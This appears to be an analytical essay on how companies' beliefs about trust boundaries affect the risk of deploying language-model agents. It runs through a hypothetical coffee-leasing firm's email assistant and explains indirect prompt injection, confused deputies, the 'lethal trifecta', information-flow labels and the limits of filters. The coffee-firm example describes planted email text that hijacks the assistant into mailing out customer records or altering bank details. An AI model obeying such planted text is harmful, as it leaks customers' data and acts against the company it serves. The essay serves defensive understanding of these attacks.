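# How enterprise mental models of trust boundaries shape AI deployment risk

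## Trust boundaries, language models and the people who decide what to trust

A trust boundary is a line in a computer system where data or requests pass between parts that the owners trust to different degrees, so something ought to check what crosses. Long before language models, security engineers drew these lines between the public internet and an office network, or between two virtual machines on the same server. Companies have now connected language models to their mail, documents, code and databases, and each connection involves a decision about which text the model may rely on and act on. That decision depends on what a developer, security reviewer or purchasing manager believes is safe, and often nobody writes it down. It is an open question whether those beliefs match the systems, and whether they have much effect on the safeguards a company ends up with.

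### Where the line goes

Threat modelling means examining a design for ways somebody might abuse it. It usually starts from a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* lists four kinds of symbol for these diagrams: interactors (people or outside systems at the edge), processes (running programs), data stores, and data flows (the arrows between them). Threat modellers add trust boundaries, often as dashed red lines. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a request that crosses a boundary often needs authentication (proof of who is asking) and authorisation (a check that they are allowed to make the request). The receiving program may also have to treat incoming data as untrusted and validate or reject it.

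A hypothetical company leases coffee machines to offices and has given its service clerks an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the internal wiki and a shared mailbox where customers write about breakdowns and invoices. It also looks up customer records and can send mail.

Its diagram has two interactors, a customer and a clerk, and one process, the assistant. The mailbox, the wiki and the customer database are stores. Arrows run from the customer to the mailbox, from the clerk to the assistant, and from each store to the assistant. A last arrow, for outgoing mail, runs from the assistant to the customer.

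The Open University's *What is Threat Modeling?* suggests, as an example, a trust boundary between public resources and those that people can reach only from the corporate network. If the red line is drawn there, it crosses the customer's arrow into the mailbox, where there is probably a spam filter, and the arrow for outgoing mail. The arrow from the mailbox to the assistant is entirely inside the boundary, so nothing in the diagram prompts anyone to check it. Teaching notes from Edinburgh Napier University put a boundary wherever data crosses an interface and its source is "in any way uncertain". That rule also puts a boundary between the mailbox and the assistant, since the company cannot be sure who wrote the mail, and perhaps another between the wiki and the assistant.

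Security specialists use "trust boundary" in several senses. *Threat Model Thursday*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, discusses a 2020 paper by Laurens Sion and colleagues that gives the term three meanings: a level of trust, an assumption about what attackers can do, and information about where software runs. The post adds a fourth, a control that separates principals, which are parties with their own identity and permissions. So a manager who reports that the company "has defined its trust boundaries" may mean a firewall, a login screen or a list of suspected attackers.

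### Who may see data and who could have written it

The two drawings of the coffee company differ because one tracks confidentiality, or who may see a piece of data, and the other tracks integrity, which in the sense that matters most here is about who could have written or changed it. Security writers usually define integrity more broadly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as keeping model behaviour, retrieved text, tool arguments, outputs, logs and stored memories correct. The narrower definition is useful because a company can often establish integrity in that sense by looking at permissions.

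The shared mailbox has high confidentiality but low integrity, because only staff can read it but anyone who has the address can write to it. The price list on the company's website is the reverse, since anyone can read it but perhaps two employees can edit it. A company that sorts its data into "public", "internal" and "confidential" records who may read each item but learns very little about who wrote it.

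Threat modelling does separate these properties. STRIDE, the checklist of threats in Microsoft's guide, lists information disclosure and tampering as different threats. But it defines tampering as unauthorised modification of data, and a stranger who writes to a public service address doesn't meet that definition, because the company invited the message. A reviewer who checked every item on the list could therefore still overlook the mailbox. The guide itself warns that STRIDE can miss important design flaws. It also tells teams to challenge their assumptions, such as the assumption that all authenticated users have benign intent.

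### How text reaches a language model

The context is all the text a model receives at one time, including standing instructions, the user's request and any documents. Retrieval is the step in which a program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and copies them into the context. A tool is a function the model can call to act or fetch data, for example to send mail or query a database. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term "agent" has no settled definition, but its working description is close to this one. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work on its own data, here the coffee company, not the company that trained the model.

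Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break an agent's work into a loop, which is easy to follow with a clerk who asks the assistant to clear the overnight mail:

1. The model receives the standing instructions (the "system prompt") and the clerk's request.
2. A retrieval program may add passages, perhaps the wiki page on refunds.
3. The model may reason in writing about what to do next.
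4. It produces a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its parameters: fetch the unread messages.
5. Ordinary software runs the call.
6. The result, here the text of the messages, goes into the context, and the loop starts again.

A conventional program usually has separate channels for commands and data, while an agent takes in everything through one context. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model still processes them as a single sequence. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to this lack of isolation between inputs that deserve different levels of trust.

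Wang and colleagues class system and user prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as partially trusted. Most research treats this last group as trusted, but they downgrade it because some studies have used it to carry out attacks. For the coffee company, the class of the refund page depends on how the page reaches the model. It is a retrieved document if a search program copies it into the context before the model starts, and a tool result if the model requests it with a tool, even though the text and the people who could have edited it are the same in both cases.

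### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model later reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories among the content that can carry indirect injections. The attacker only has to be able to write somewhere the model reads, and doesn't need a password or a malicious program.

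The coffee company might receive a message overnight that looks like a complaint about a broken grinder but also contains text that reads like an order to the assistant. In the morning the clerk asks the assistant to clear the mail. The assistant fetches the message, which puts the planted order in the same context as the clerk's request. If the model treats the order as part of the job, it looks up a batch of customer records and emails them to an outside address. The mail server accepted an ordinary message, the database answered a query from an authorised account, and the mail tool sent what the assistant gave it. A program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, as the assistant does here, is called a confused deputy in older security writing.

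The outcome depends on that authority at least as much as on the wording of the message. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Protecting secrecy therefore addresses only part of the problem. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues gathered up to October 2025, 30 covered attacks on integrity, mostly by hijacking the agent's goal or actions, and four covered attacks on confidentiality. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, and criminals may prefer other attacks. Still, the leak at the coffee company begins with a failure of integrity, because the data gets out only after the assistant treats a stranger's text as trustworthy.

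### Every input to the invented assistant

| What enters the context | Who can write to it | What the assistant could do after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company's developers; the supplier, if it ships a template | Repeat the same mistake in every task |
| The clerk's request | The clerk, anyone using the clerk's account, and the author of any text the clerk pastes in | Look up records and send mail on the clerk's behalf |
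| Mailbox messages and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Mail customer records to a stranger, or send a customer a false answer |
| Wiki pages | All staff, contractors with accounts, and outsiders whose text staff have copied in | Quote a false refund rule or bank account number for months |
| Customer records | Sales and service staff; customers, through a web form with a free-text field | Open other customers' records because of something in that field |
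| Tool descriptions and results | The supplier of each connection; outside mail servers, which return error notices as text | Choose the wrong tool, or resend a message to a new address |
| Notes kept from earlier tasks, if the product has a memory | The assistant, drawing on any of the above | Act on planted text after staff have deleted the original message |

The entries on the right are examples. Unless the company sets limits, the assistant can look up anything its account allows and write to anyone after reading any of these inputs, including an email from a stranger.

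The wiki is hard to classify because its pages can contain text from outside the company. If a clerk copies a supplier's email into a page on descaling, the page carries the clerk's name and sits on the internal network, but the text's provenance, the record of who wrote it and how it got there, is lost. Anyone who checks the page later will see what looks like an internal document written by a colleague.

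Least privilege, the old rule that a person or program should have only the access its task needs, would reduce these risks. The Frontier Model Forum examines a similar email agent and notes that the theft requires untrusted content, private data and a way to send something out, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The Forum suggests removing or restricting any one of the three, for instance by processing mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. It also acknowledges that such limits can make an agent less useful. If the coffee company's service mailbox ignored unknown senders, it would turn away new customers. Allowing replies only to the address already on the customer's record would cause little disruption and would stop the bulk leak, but the assistant could still give a customer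 a wrong bank account number.

### Whose beliefs matter

A folk model, or mental model, is a person's working picture of how a system and its attackers behave. People base decisions on it whether or not it is accurate. Security researchers have used the idea to study ordinary computer users, but professionals have mental models too, and at least five groups of people at the coffee company act on theirs.

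A developer decides which stores to connect and whether the software marks mailbox text as coming from outside. A developer who thinks of the mailbox as "our data" will probably never consider marking it. Security staff review the design, and where they draw the trust boundary determines which data flows they examine. Executives set the launch date, which limits the time for review. Buyers choose the product, perhaps relying on a certificate that covers how the supplier stores data but not who can write to the mailbox. The clerks supervise the assistant day to day, and if it asks them before sending each message, their idea of what a suspicious message looks like becomes one of the safeguards.

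The Frontier Model Forum similarly divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, tool suppliers, outside services and users, and observes that each controls different layers of the system. Its members build the models, so they have an interest in how much responsibility falls on deployers and users, but the observation about control is right. Because control is divided, an executive's mistaken beliefs affect different safeguards than a clerk's do, so a survey of executives alone provides little evidence about what clerks will approve.

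Several beliefs could plausibly shape the risk of deploying AI, including that internal data can be trusted, that reading is harmless and that human review will catch whatever gets through. These beliefs are understandable. The first worked reasonably well when only colleagues read internal pages, because they could judge for themselves whether an odd sentence was an instruction.

### How widely companies use agents

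By late 2026, agents are common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's May and June survey of 1,719 people. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which all handle many internal documents and a lot of code.

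Other figures are higher or lower depending on what the pollster counts. KPMG (2026) found 62% of organisations "building, testing, or deploying" agents in the third quarter, which includes projects not yet in use. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents to a survey by the services company Genpact had agents in production, but only 20% described the use as broad and consistent.

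Official statistics, which cover many more small firms, show lower adoption. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* cites a US Census figure that 24.6% of all businesses used AI of any kind in the survey period ending 4 October. For firms with 250 or more employees, Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% over six recent surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees were using large language models in June. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against averaging such figures because they describe different populations and behaviour. A count of agents also doesn't show how many can both read outside text and act on it, which is the number that would matter most for the coffee company's problem.

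The spread of agents also means that many companies have already chosen their first safeguards. Microsoft advises that adding security during design is "much cheaper and less risky" than adding it afterwards. The guide offers no figures, and the advice concerns software in general, so for agents it is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding. It probably holds for only some safeguards. The coffee company could put a classifier that looks for hostile text in front of the assistant within days, or switch on an approval prompt for outgoing mail if the product has one. Labelling wiki text by its source would be harder, because somebody would have to work out where years of pasted paragraphs came from. Cutting the assistant's access also gets harder once clerks rely on it for their morning work.

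### Turning the question into something testable

The suspicion that beliefs about trust shape deployment risk contains three claims, any of which could be false on its own. One is that people in these jobs hold identifiable beliefs about which data is trusted. If they do, a developer who draws the coffee company's diagram now and again next month should put the trust boundary in much the same place, and two researchers who read the interview should classify the developer's answer the same way. If the answers change with the wording of the question, there may be no stable belief to study.

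Another claim is that the beliefs differ from how the systems behave. This is the easiest claim to check, at least in principle. A researcher can ask the clerks to list everyone whose text can reach the assistant and compare the list with the actual permissions, or send a harmless test message and see what the assistant does.

It is hard to show that beliefs affect which safeguards a company adopts. A correlation would not be enough, because people also adjust their beliefs to fit what their employer has already bought. A better study would record beliefs before the company chooses, or compare companies whose staff see the risk differently but whose products offer the same safeguards at a similar cost. Default settings, price, deadlines, a customer's contract or the law could also explain the choice. The coffee company's developer may know that strangers can write to the mailbox and connect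 it anyway, because the product has no way to label the mail. Another company may restrict outgoing mail because its messages once landed on a spam blacklist, and so block the theft of its customer records even though nobody there has heard of prompt injection.

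## How familiar security ideas carry over to language models

The people who decide what the coffee company's assistant may read and do probably learned about security from other systems, such as file servers, websites and payroll software. They could bring six beliefs from those systems: that internal data can be trusted, that the main danger is data leaking out, that reading is harmless, that an approved supplier is safe, that the model or a filter can tell instructions from data, and that human review will catch any remaining problems. This list is the reference's own, not an established scale. Each belief was reasonable in some older setting, so a sensible person might still hold it.

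### Where the six beliefs come from

Trusting internal data made sense when a firewall separated the office from the internet and employees wrote nearly everything behind it. Security architects were already abandoning that perimeter, an approach called zero trust, before companies connected language models to their data. Trusting internal data fails when a program copies an internal page into a model's context, because no employee reads the page first and questions an odd sentence. Specialists can make the same assumption. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on defending agents, gives a corporate database search as an example of a tool that returns "confidential and trusted" information. But the coffee company's customer database has a free-text field that customers fill in themselves.

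The main danger with a payroll file is that the wrong person reads it, and encryption, classification and access reviews all address that. They are not enough for an agent that calls tools, because the text a model has read affects what it does next. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor reported that an attacker could post text in a public Slack channel that made Slack's AI assistant show another user a link that leaked private data. According to Willison, Slack replied that it intends every member of a workspace to be able to search and view messages in public channels. Slack was right about who may read the message, but PromptArmor's complaint was about how the message could change the assistant's answers.

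The idea that reading is harmless comes from file permissions, where an auditor with a read-only account can't alter the books. Reading was never completely safe, since attackers have long hidden malicious code in documents, but reading plain text nearly was. With an agent, even plain text can do harm, because it can change the agent's next tool call. The coffee company's assistant can leave the mailbox unchanged and still send a different email than it otherwise would have because of what it read.

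Buyers approve a supplier after checking its hosting, staff and software, and a digital signature shows that an update came from that supplier. This works fairly well for a payroll program that does the same few things every month. But even an excellent supplier's mail connector delivers messages to the model from strangers, whom the approval doesn't cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, makes the general point that authentication "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness".

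Databases can separate instructions from data very well if developers use them properly. The belief that language models can do the same fails when the model processes both as one sequence, though it is partly true of newer models, which resist many attacks. Filters are also an established defense, and many companies put a web application firewall in front of a website to block known attacks. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares filters for language models to these firewalls and describes the filters as at best a safety net.

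Human review works for bank transfers because the second signatory sees the payee and the sum, and has perhaps a few transfers a day to check. It fails for an AI agent's approval prompts if the reviewer sees a command but not its effect, or gets too many prompts to read. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

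### Why the SQL injection fix has no equivalent

SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection is an attack that adds commands to those queries. Suppose the coffee company's website lets customers type a name to find their service contract, and its code carelessly pastes the typed text into the middle of a query. A customer can type a quotation mark to end the name early, then add a command in SQL. The database runs the command because it receives a single string and parses all of it as SQL.

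The standard fix is a parameterised query. The developer writes the query with a placeholder, as in `SELECT * FROM contracts WHERE name = ?`, and the database parses that text first, which fixes the structure of the query. The database receives the customer's text separately and uses it only as a value. If somebody types a command, the database looks for a customer whose name matches the text of that command.

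The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content. On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against taking that comparison too far. David C argues that SQL injection can be fully fixed because a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. A developer can label one part of the text "instructions" and another "data", but the model has no parser that enforces the labels. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be mitigated as thoroughly as SQL injection.

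Researchers have tried to adapt parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, to language models. *StruQ* (2024) proposed "structured queries", in which an application supplies the prompt and the data separately and a front end joins them with special separators. Unlike a parameterised query, this defence depends on training, which teaches the model not to look for instructions in the data part. It looked promising in tests on at least 15 types of attack. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks other researchers optimised against StruQ succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time on one benchmark and almost always on another.

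Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggest why labels are so weak. They measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that this depends more on how the text sounds than on the role the software assigns to it. When text in a tool result reads like a user's request, the model represents it much like a real one. For the coffee company, a polite email that sounds like a clerk could therefore be more dangerous than one full of obvious commands.

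The SQL lesson transfers directly in one case, the symbols that models reserve to mark where one speaker's turn ends and another begins. Some software converts the same characters in untrusted text into real markers. Willison, drawing on a warning by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, explains that developers can prevent this by encoding those characters as ordinary text. An attacker then can't forge a marker, but can still write something between the real markers that persuades the model.

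Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the argument a mathematical form. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same list whether the token came from the developer or from a stranger. Suppose somebody has to guess, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a piece of text was trusted, and the two cases are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

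½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect separation. But for the later layers, where text has already mixed with its surroundings, they assume that the two sets overlap rather than proving it. The theorem also gives no failure rate, so it is compatible with a model that almost never fails.

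Recent models fail less often in some settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, but more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as they do in the coffee company's case. Attackers can also retry, since a stranger can send a hundred emails to a service mailbox. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, Narisetty and colleagues cite an attack success rate against coding agents of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

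Willison (2025) argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. Parameterised queries give complete protection when developers apply them correctly, and if SQL defences worked only 99% of the time, no system with a database would be safe. That standard seems right for an assistant that can email the whole customer table, but it may be too strict for one that can only draft replies for a clerk to check, since one successful attack in a hundred would do limited damage there.

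Some sources accept the comparison. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as an evolution of older injection and confused-deputy flaws, and course slides from UT Austin call it "Old bug class, new surface". Narisetty and colleagues put it in the same family but note that SQL has a grammar that lets a database separate code from data, while natural language doesn't. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), on agents that query databases, similarly finds prompt injection harder to fix than SQL injection because SQL has a well-defined parser. There is broad agreement that an attacker's data ends up working as an instruction. The danger is that a developer who hears "it's like SQL injection" may expect an equally simple fix.

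### Hardy's compiler

David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase refers to *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so staff gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also choose where the compiler wrote optional debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user presumably didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

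Hardy found it hard to say which line of code was wrong. A rule against writing to the system directory would have blocked legitimate requests, and a rule protecting the billing file would have missed other sensitive files. The code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. The underlying problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user and the company, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

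Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would send the compiler a token for the debugging file with the request, and the compiler would use it to write the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no token for it.

The coffee company's assistant also has several sources of authority, including its own account and the clerk's request, and it reads text from people who have very little authority. The compiler's programmers, however, knew whose authority each write was meant to use and lacked only a way to express it. No line of an agent's code contains that knowledge, because the model works out what to do from text from mixed sources while the task is running. This is why David C regards language models as *inherently* confusable, whereas developers can fix a classical confused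 deputy.

The deputy comparison also covers a case that SQL injection leaves out. Hardy's compiler expected a file name and received one, so it never mistook data for a command. Similarly, a stranger could email the coffee company claiming that a customer's bank details have changed, and the assistant could copy the new account number into the real customer's record while doing exactly what the clerk asked. The failure is that an unverified claim was enough to change a record, and a filter for hidden instructions would not catch it because the email contains none.

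David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule he credits to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. After reading a customer's message, the assistant could do only what that customer could do, perhaps view the customer's record and request a repair. Something close to Hardy's token would also help. When a clerk opens a complaint, ordinary software could give the assistant permission to reply only to that customer. The model might still be confused, but it couldn't send the customer table to a stranger.

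### The three capabilities and the worker at the window

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) offers a test that a buyer can apply without knowing how a model works. It checks whether a system combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send something out. The coffee company's assistant has all three. A clerk can create the same combination by connecting two harmless-looking products to one agent. Willison's example of a single product with all three is GitHub's official connector, which could read public reports from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

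The test works for theft but not for every harm. Planting the false bank account number takes only untrusted text and permission to edit a record, with no secret and no message to the attacker. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a test that covers both cases. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

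OpenAI also compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Customers will lie to this worker, and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the employer caps the refunds. OpenAI argues that the most effective attacks now look like social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person with a plausible story. It says filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

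*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, compares language models with a drive-through worker whose customer orders a burger and asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses, drawing on instinct, training and a sense of who normally asks for what, and can call a manager if something feels off. According to the essay, language models reduce this context to similarity between pieces of text. It concludes that an agent can have only two of three qualities, fast, smart and secure, and suggests that a drive-through agent should handle only food orders and pass everything else to a manager.

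That trilemma is a rule of thumb not based on measurements, and sending every odd request to a manager depends on the manager's attention. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from how companies train them. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but it has also called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

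In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam goes further and compares agents to insiders who need watching. Comparing agents to people helps with setting limits, since most managers know not to let a new employee refund any amount to anyone. But the comparison can mislead about scale. Every clerk at the coffee company uses the same assistant, so a trick that fools it could work through any of them, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

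### The least trusted input

Hardy's problem has a more general form. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, define formally what it means for a program to be free of such attacks and relate the definition to information-flow integrity, the study of which sources influence which results. The basic rule is that an output is no more trustworthy than the least trusted input that influenced it:

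trust(output) ≤ min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input *n*))

Narisetty and colleagues trace the rule to the integrity model that Kenneth Biba developed in the 1970s. In one version of that model, a program that reads low-trust data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything above it.

Costa and colleagues use two labels, trusted and untrusted, to apply the rule to agents. A combination is trusted only if every part of it is trusted. An agent may take a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if the label is still trusted. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context influenced a model's answer, so the usual practice is to count all of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this a "conservative over-approximation".

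A company can list the possible readers and writers of each source instead of using two labels, much as *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tracks who may observe data and which sources influenced it. If the assistant combines the public price list with the shared mailbox in one answer, only the clerks should see it, because only they may read both sources. Everyone could have influenced the answer, because everyone can write to at least one of the sources. Mixing data shortens the list of permitted readers and lengthens the list of possible writers, so a reply that looks suitably confidential can still be influenced by a stranger.

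The rule only means that the assistant shouldn't act on an untrusted answer as if a colleague had written it. The answer may still be true, and most customers who report a broken grinder do have one.

How often would this matter? Suppose outsiders wrote 5% of the passages in the company's document store, including text that staff have pasted into the wiki, and the retrieval program picks 10 passages at random for each request. The chance that none of them is an outsider's is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one is an outsider's is therefore

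1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The table gives the same calculation for other shares and numbers of passages.

| Share of passages by outsiders | 3 passages retrieved | 10 passages retrieved | 50 passages retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A manager who knows that the company wrote 95% of the store may naturally call it internal. Under the integrity rule, four requests in ten would still produce an untrusted answer. That figure is the chance that a request includes an outsider's text, whether or not the text contains an attack.

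The calculation assumes that each pick is independent and has the same chance of landing on an outsider's passage. Real retrieval programs select relevant passages, and outsiders' text clusters by subject. If half of the clerks' questions concern holiday rules, where outsiders wrote nothing, and half concern machine faults, where outsiders wrote 10% of the passages, the average chance falls to about 33%, but the chance is zero for holiday questions and 65% for fault questions.

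The assumption is much less accurate when there is an attacker, because an attacker can write text that the program is likely to retrieve. PromptArmor's planted Slack message mentioned what the victim was likely to ask about. A stranger could target the coffee company's assistant by sending a message full of phrases such as "refund for a leaking machine" and waiting for a clerk to ask about such a refund. The chance that the assistant retrieves the message for that question could be close to 100%, even if the message is one passage in a hundred thousand.

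The rule also depends on someone assigning the first labels correctly. Costa and colleagues treat the user's message as trusted by default, but a clerk can paste a stranger's email into it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of Costa and colleagues' system treats unlabeled data as trusted, including text that someone forgot to label.

Treating too much data as untrusted also causes problems. If the assistant reads the overnight mail at nine o'clock and keeps it in its context, everything it does for the rest of the morning carries the label U. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this problem label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer help anyone decide. The company could ask a clerk to approve each action, but it would then rely on human review again. It could also have an employee check particular wiki pages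 and mark them as trusted, which security researchers call endorsement. That would be manageable for the refund rules but not for the mailbox.

### What the older comparisons still get right

A defender of the SQL comparison can reply that developers separated the customer's text from the query by changing the system around it, and that they can do something similar for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and for enforcing rules where the model's requests turn into actions. Narisetty and colleagues draw the same lesson from the history of injection attacks, in which they say structural defenses won out over detection.

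The mathematical result does not contradict this reply, because Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which an outside mechanism decides whether a tool may run. A limit on who can receive the assistant's mail is a mechanism of this kind, and it applies whether or not the model followed a stranger's instruction. David C also recommends such safeguards, so the two sides agree more on what to build than the title of the NCSC post suggests.

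Still, this restores only part of the separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that even perfect separation of instructions from data would probably not be enough, since hostile data can still corrupt the details of an action the user wanted. More ambitious designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans the work, but this somewhat limits what the agent can do.

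Buffer overflows may be a better comparison than SQL injection. In a buffer overflow attack, a program writes more data into memory than it has room for, and the computer runs the excess as code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares defences against prompt injection to data execution prevention, in which an operating system marks areas of memory as data that the computer may not run. It adds that language models have no equally robust defence yet, so enforcement has to come from outside the model. Pant and colleagues note that engineers needed about three decades and many layers of protection to bring buffer overflows under control. A manager who has that history in mind would expect several imperfect safeguards and years of work, rather than the quick fix that parameterised queries might suggest.

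### Evidence about systems and evidence about people

These arguments show how a belief could go wrong, but not that anyone in a company holds it. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, writes that many security professionals with web experience misunderstand prompt injection, based on his conversations with them. He is well placed to notice this, but he gives no count and doesn't describe the people he spoke to. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* turned his remark into a warning that "many users" were making the comparison and putting their systems at risk, though his post contains no evidence about users in general.

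Willison similarly reports that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users trick a chatbot into saying something forbidden, often dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model supplier. He has followed the subject since 2022 and may well be right, but this too is one person's impression. The UT Austin slides show what a university teaches about SQL injection and prompt injection, but a student could learn from them that the two are related without concluding that they have the same fix.

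A person's favourite comparison does not determine what they will build, since habit and budget matter too. Slack's reply to PromptArmor is more direct evidence, because the company wrote it about its own product while deciding whether to act, but it may reflect only how one employee understood a video.

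## What earlier research shows about security beliefs and workplace culture

Long before anyone connected language models to email, researchers studied how people's beliefs about security affect their behaviour with home computers, passwords and ordinary software. The suspicion that people who misunderstand an attack choose the wrong safeguard comes largely from this work. It also gives reasons to doubt that their understanding matters as much as money, time and managers' priorities.

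### What home users thought a hacker wanted

For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed 33 home users in the American Midwest to find out why people ignore good security advice. He asked the first 23 about the threats they knew and the precautions they took, then gave the other 10 hypothetical scenarios to probe the reasoning he had heard from the first group. He sorted the answers into eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers.

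Some people knew only that viruses were bad. Others thought of a virus as a badly written program that makes a computer crash, as a prank, or as a criminal's tool for quietly collecting bank details. People pictured hackers as young show-offs, burglars who would break into any computer, criminals who went after "big fish" such as banks and rich people, or contractors who stole large databases for other criminals.

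Each model made some advice look sensible and some look pointless. People who thought a virus was a badly written program were careful about what they downloaded, but saw little need for antivirus software because they expected to be safe if they never ran a bad program. Antivirus software makes much more sense if a virus is a criminal's tool that hides. People who believed attackers go after big fish thought they had nothing worth stealing, so most precautions seemed meant for somebody else.

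None of the eight models explained botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals use to send spam or attack websites. A botnet's operator wants the computer and its internet connection, and doesn't care whether the owner is rich. Wash thought this gap was one reason botnets were so hard to eliminate. The coffee company's manager could make a similar mistake by asking whether the service mailbox contains anything worth stealing, when an attacker may want the mailbox only as a way to reach the assistant.

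Wash's interviews show how people justified their choices, which may differ from how they made them. Somebody who disliked antivirus software because it slowed the computer down could have found the big-fish story convenient. Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, later surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to report protecting themselves. Weak beliefs may not be the cause, though, since people who are interested in computers may both form firmer beliefs and install more security software. The result suggests that a developer who has never thought about who writes the wiki could be a bigger problem than one who has thought about it and got it wrong.

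### Rules that cost too much to follow

Unlike home users, employees mostly don't choose their own security precautions. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) drew on 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviews with 30 people at two companies. Staff broke the rules partly because they couldn't remember so many passwords. Security departments also told them little about real threats, so they made up their own ideas about which systems needed protection. They tended to consider personnel files more sensitive than customer records or financial data, a ranking their employers probably wouldn't have shared.

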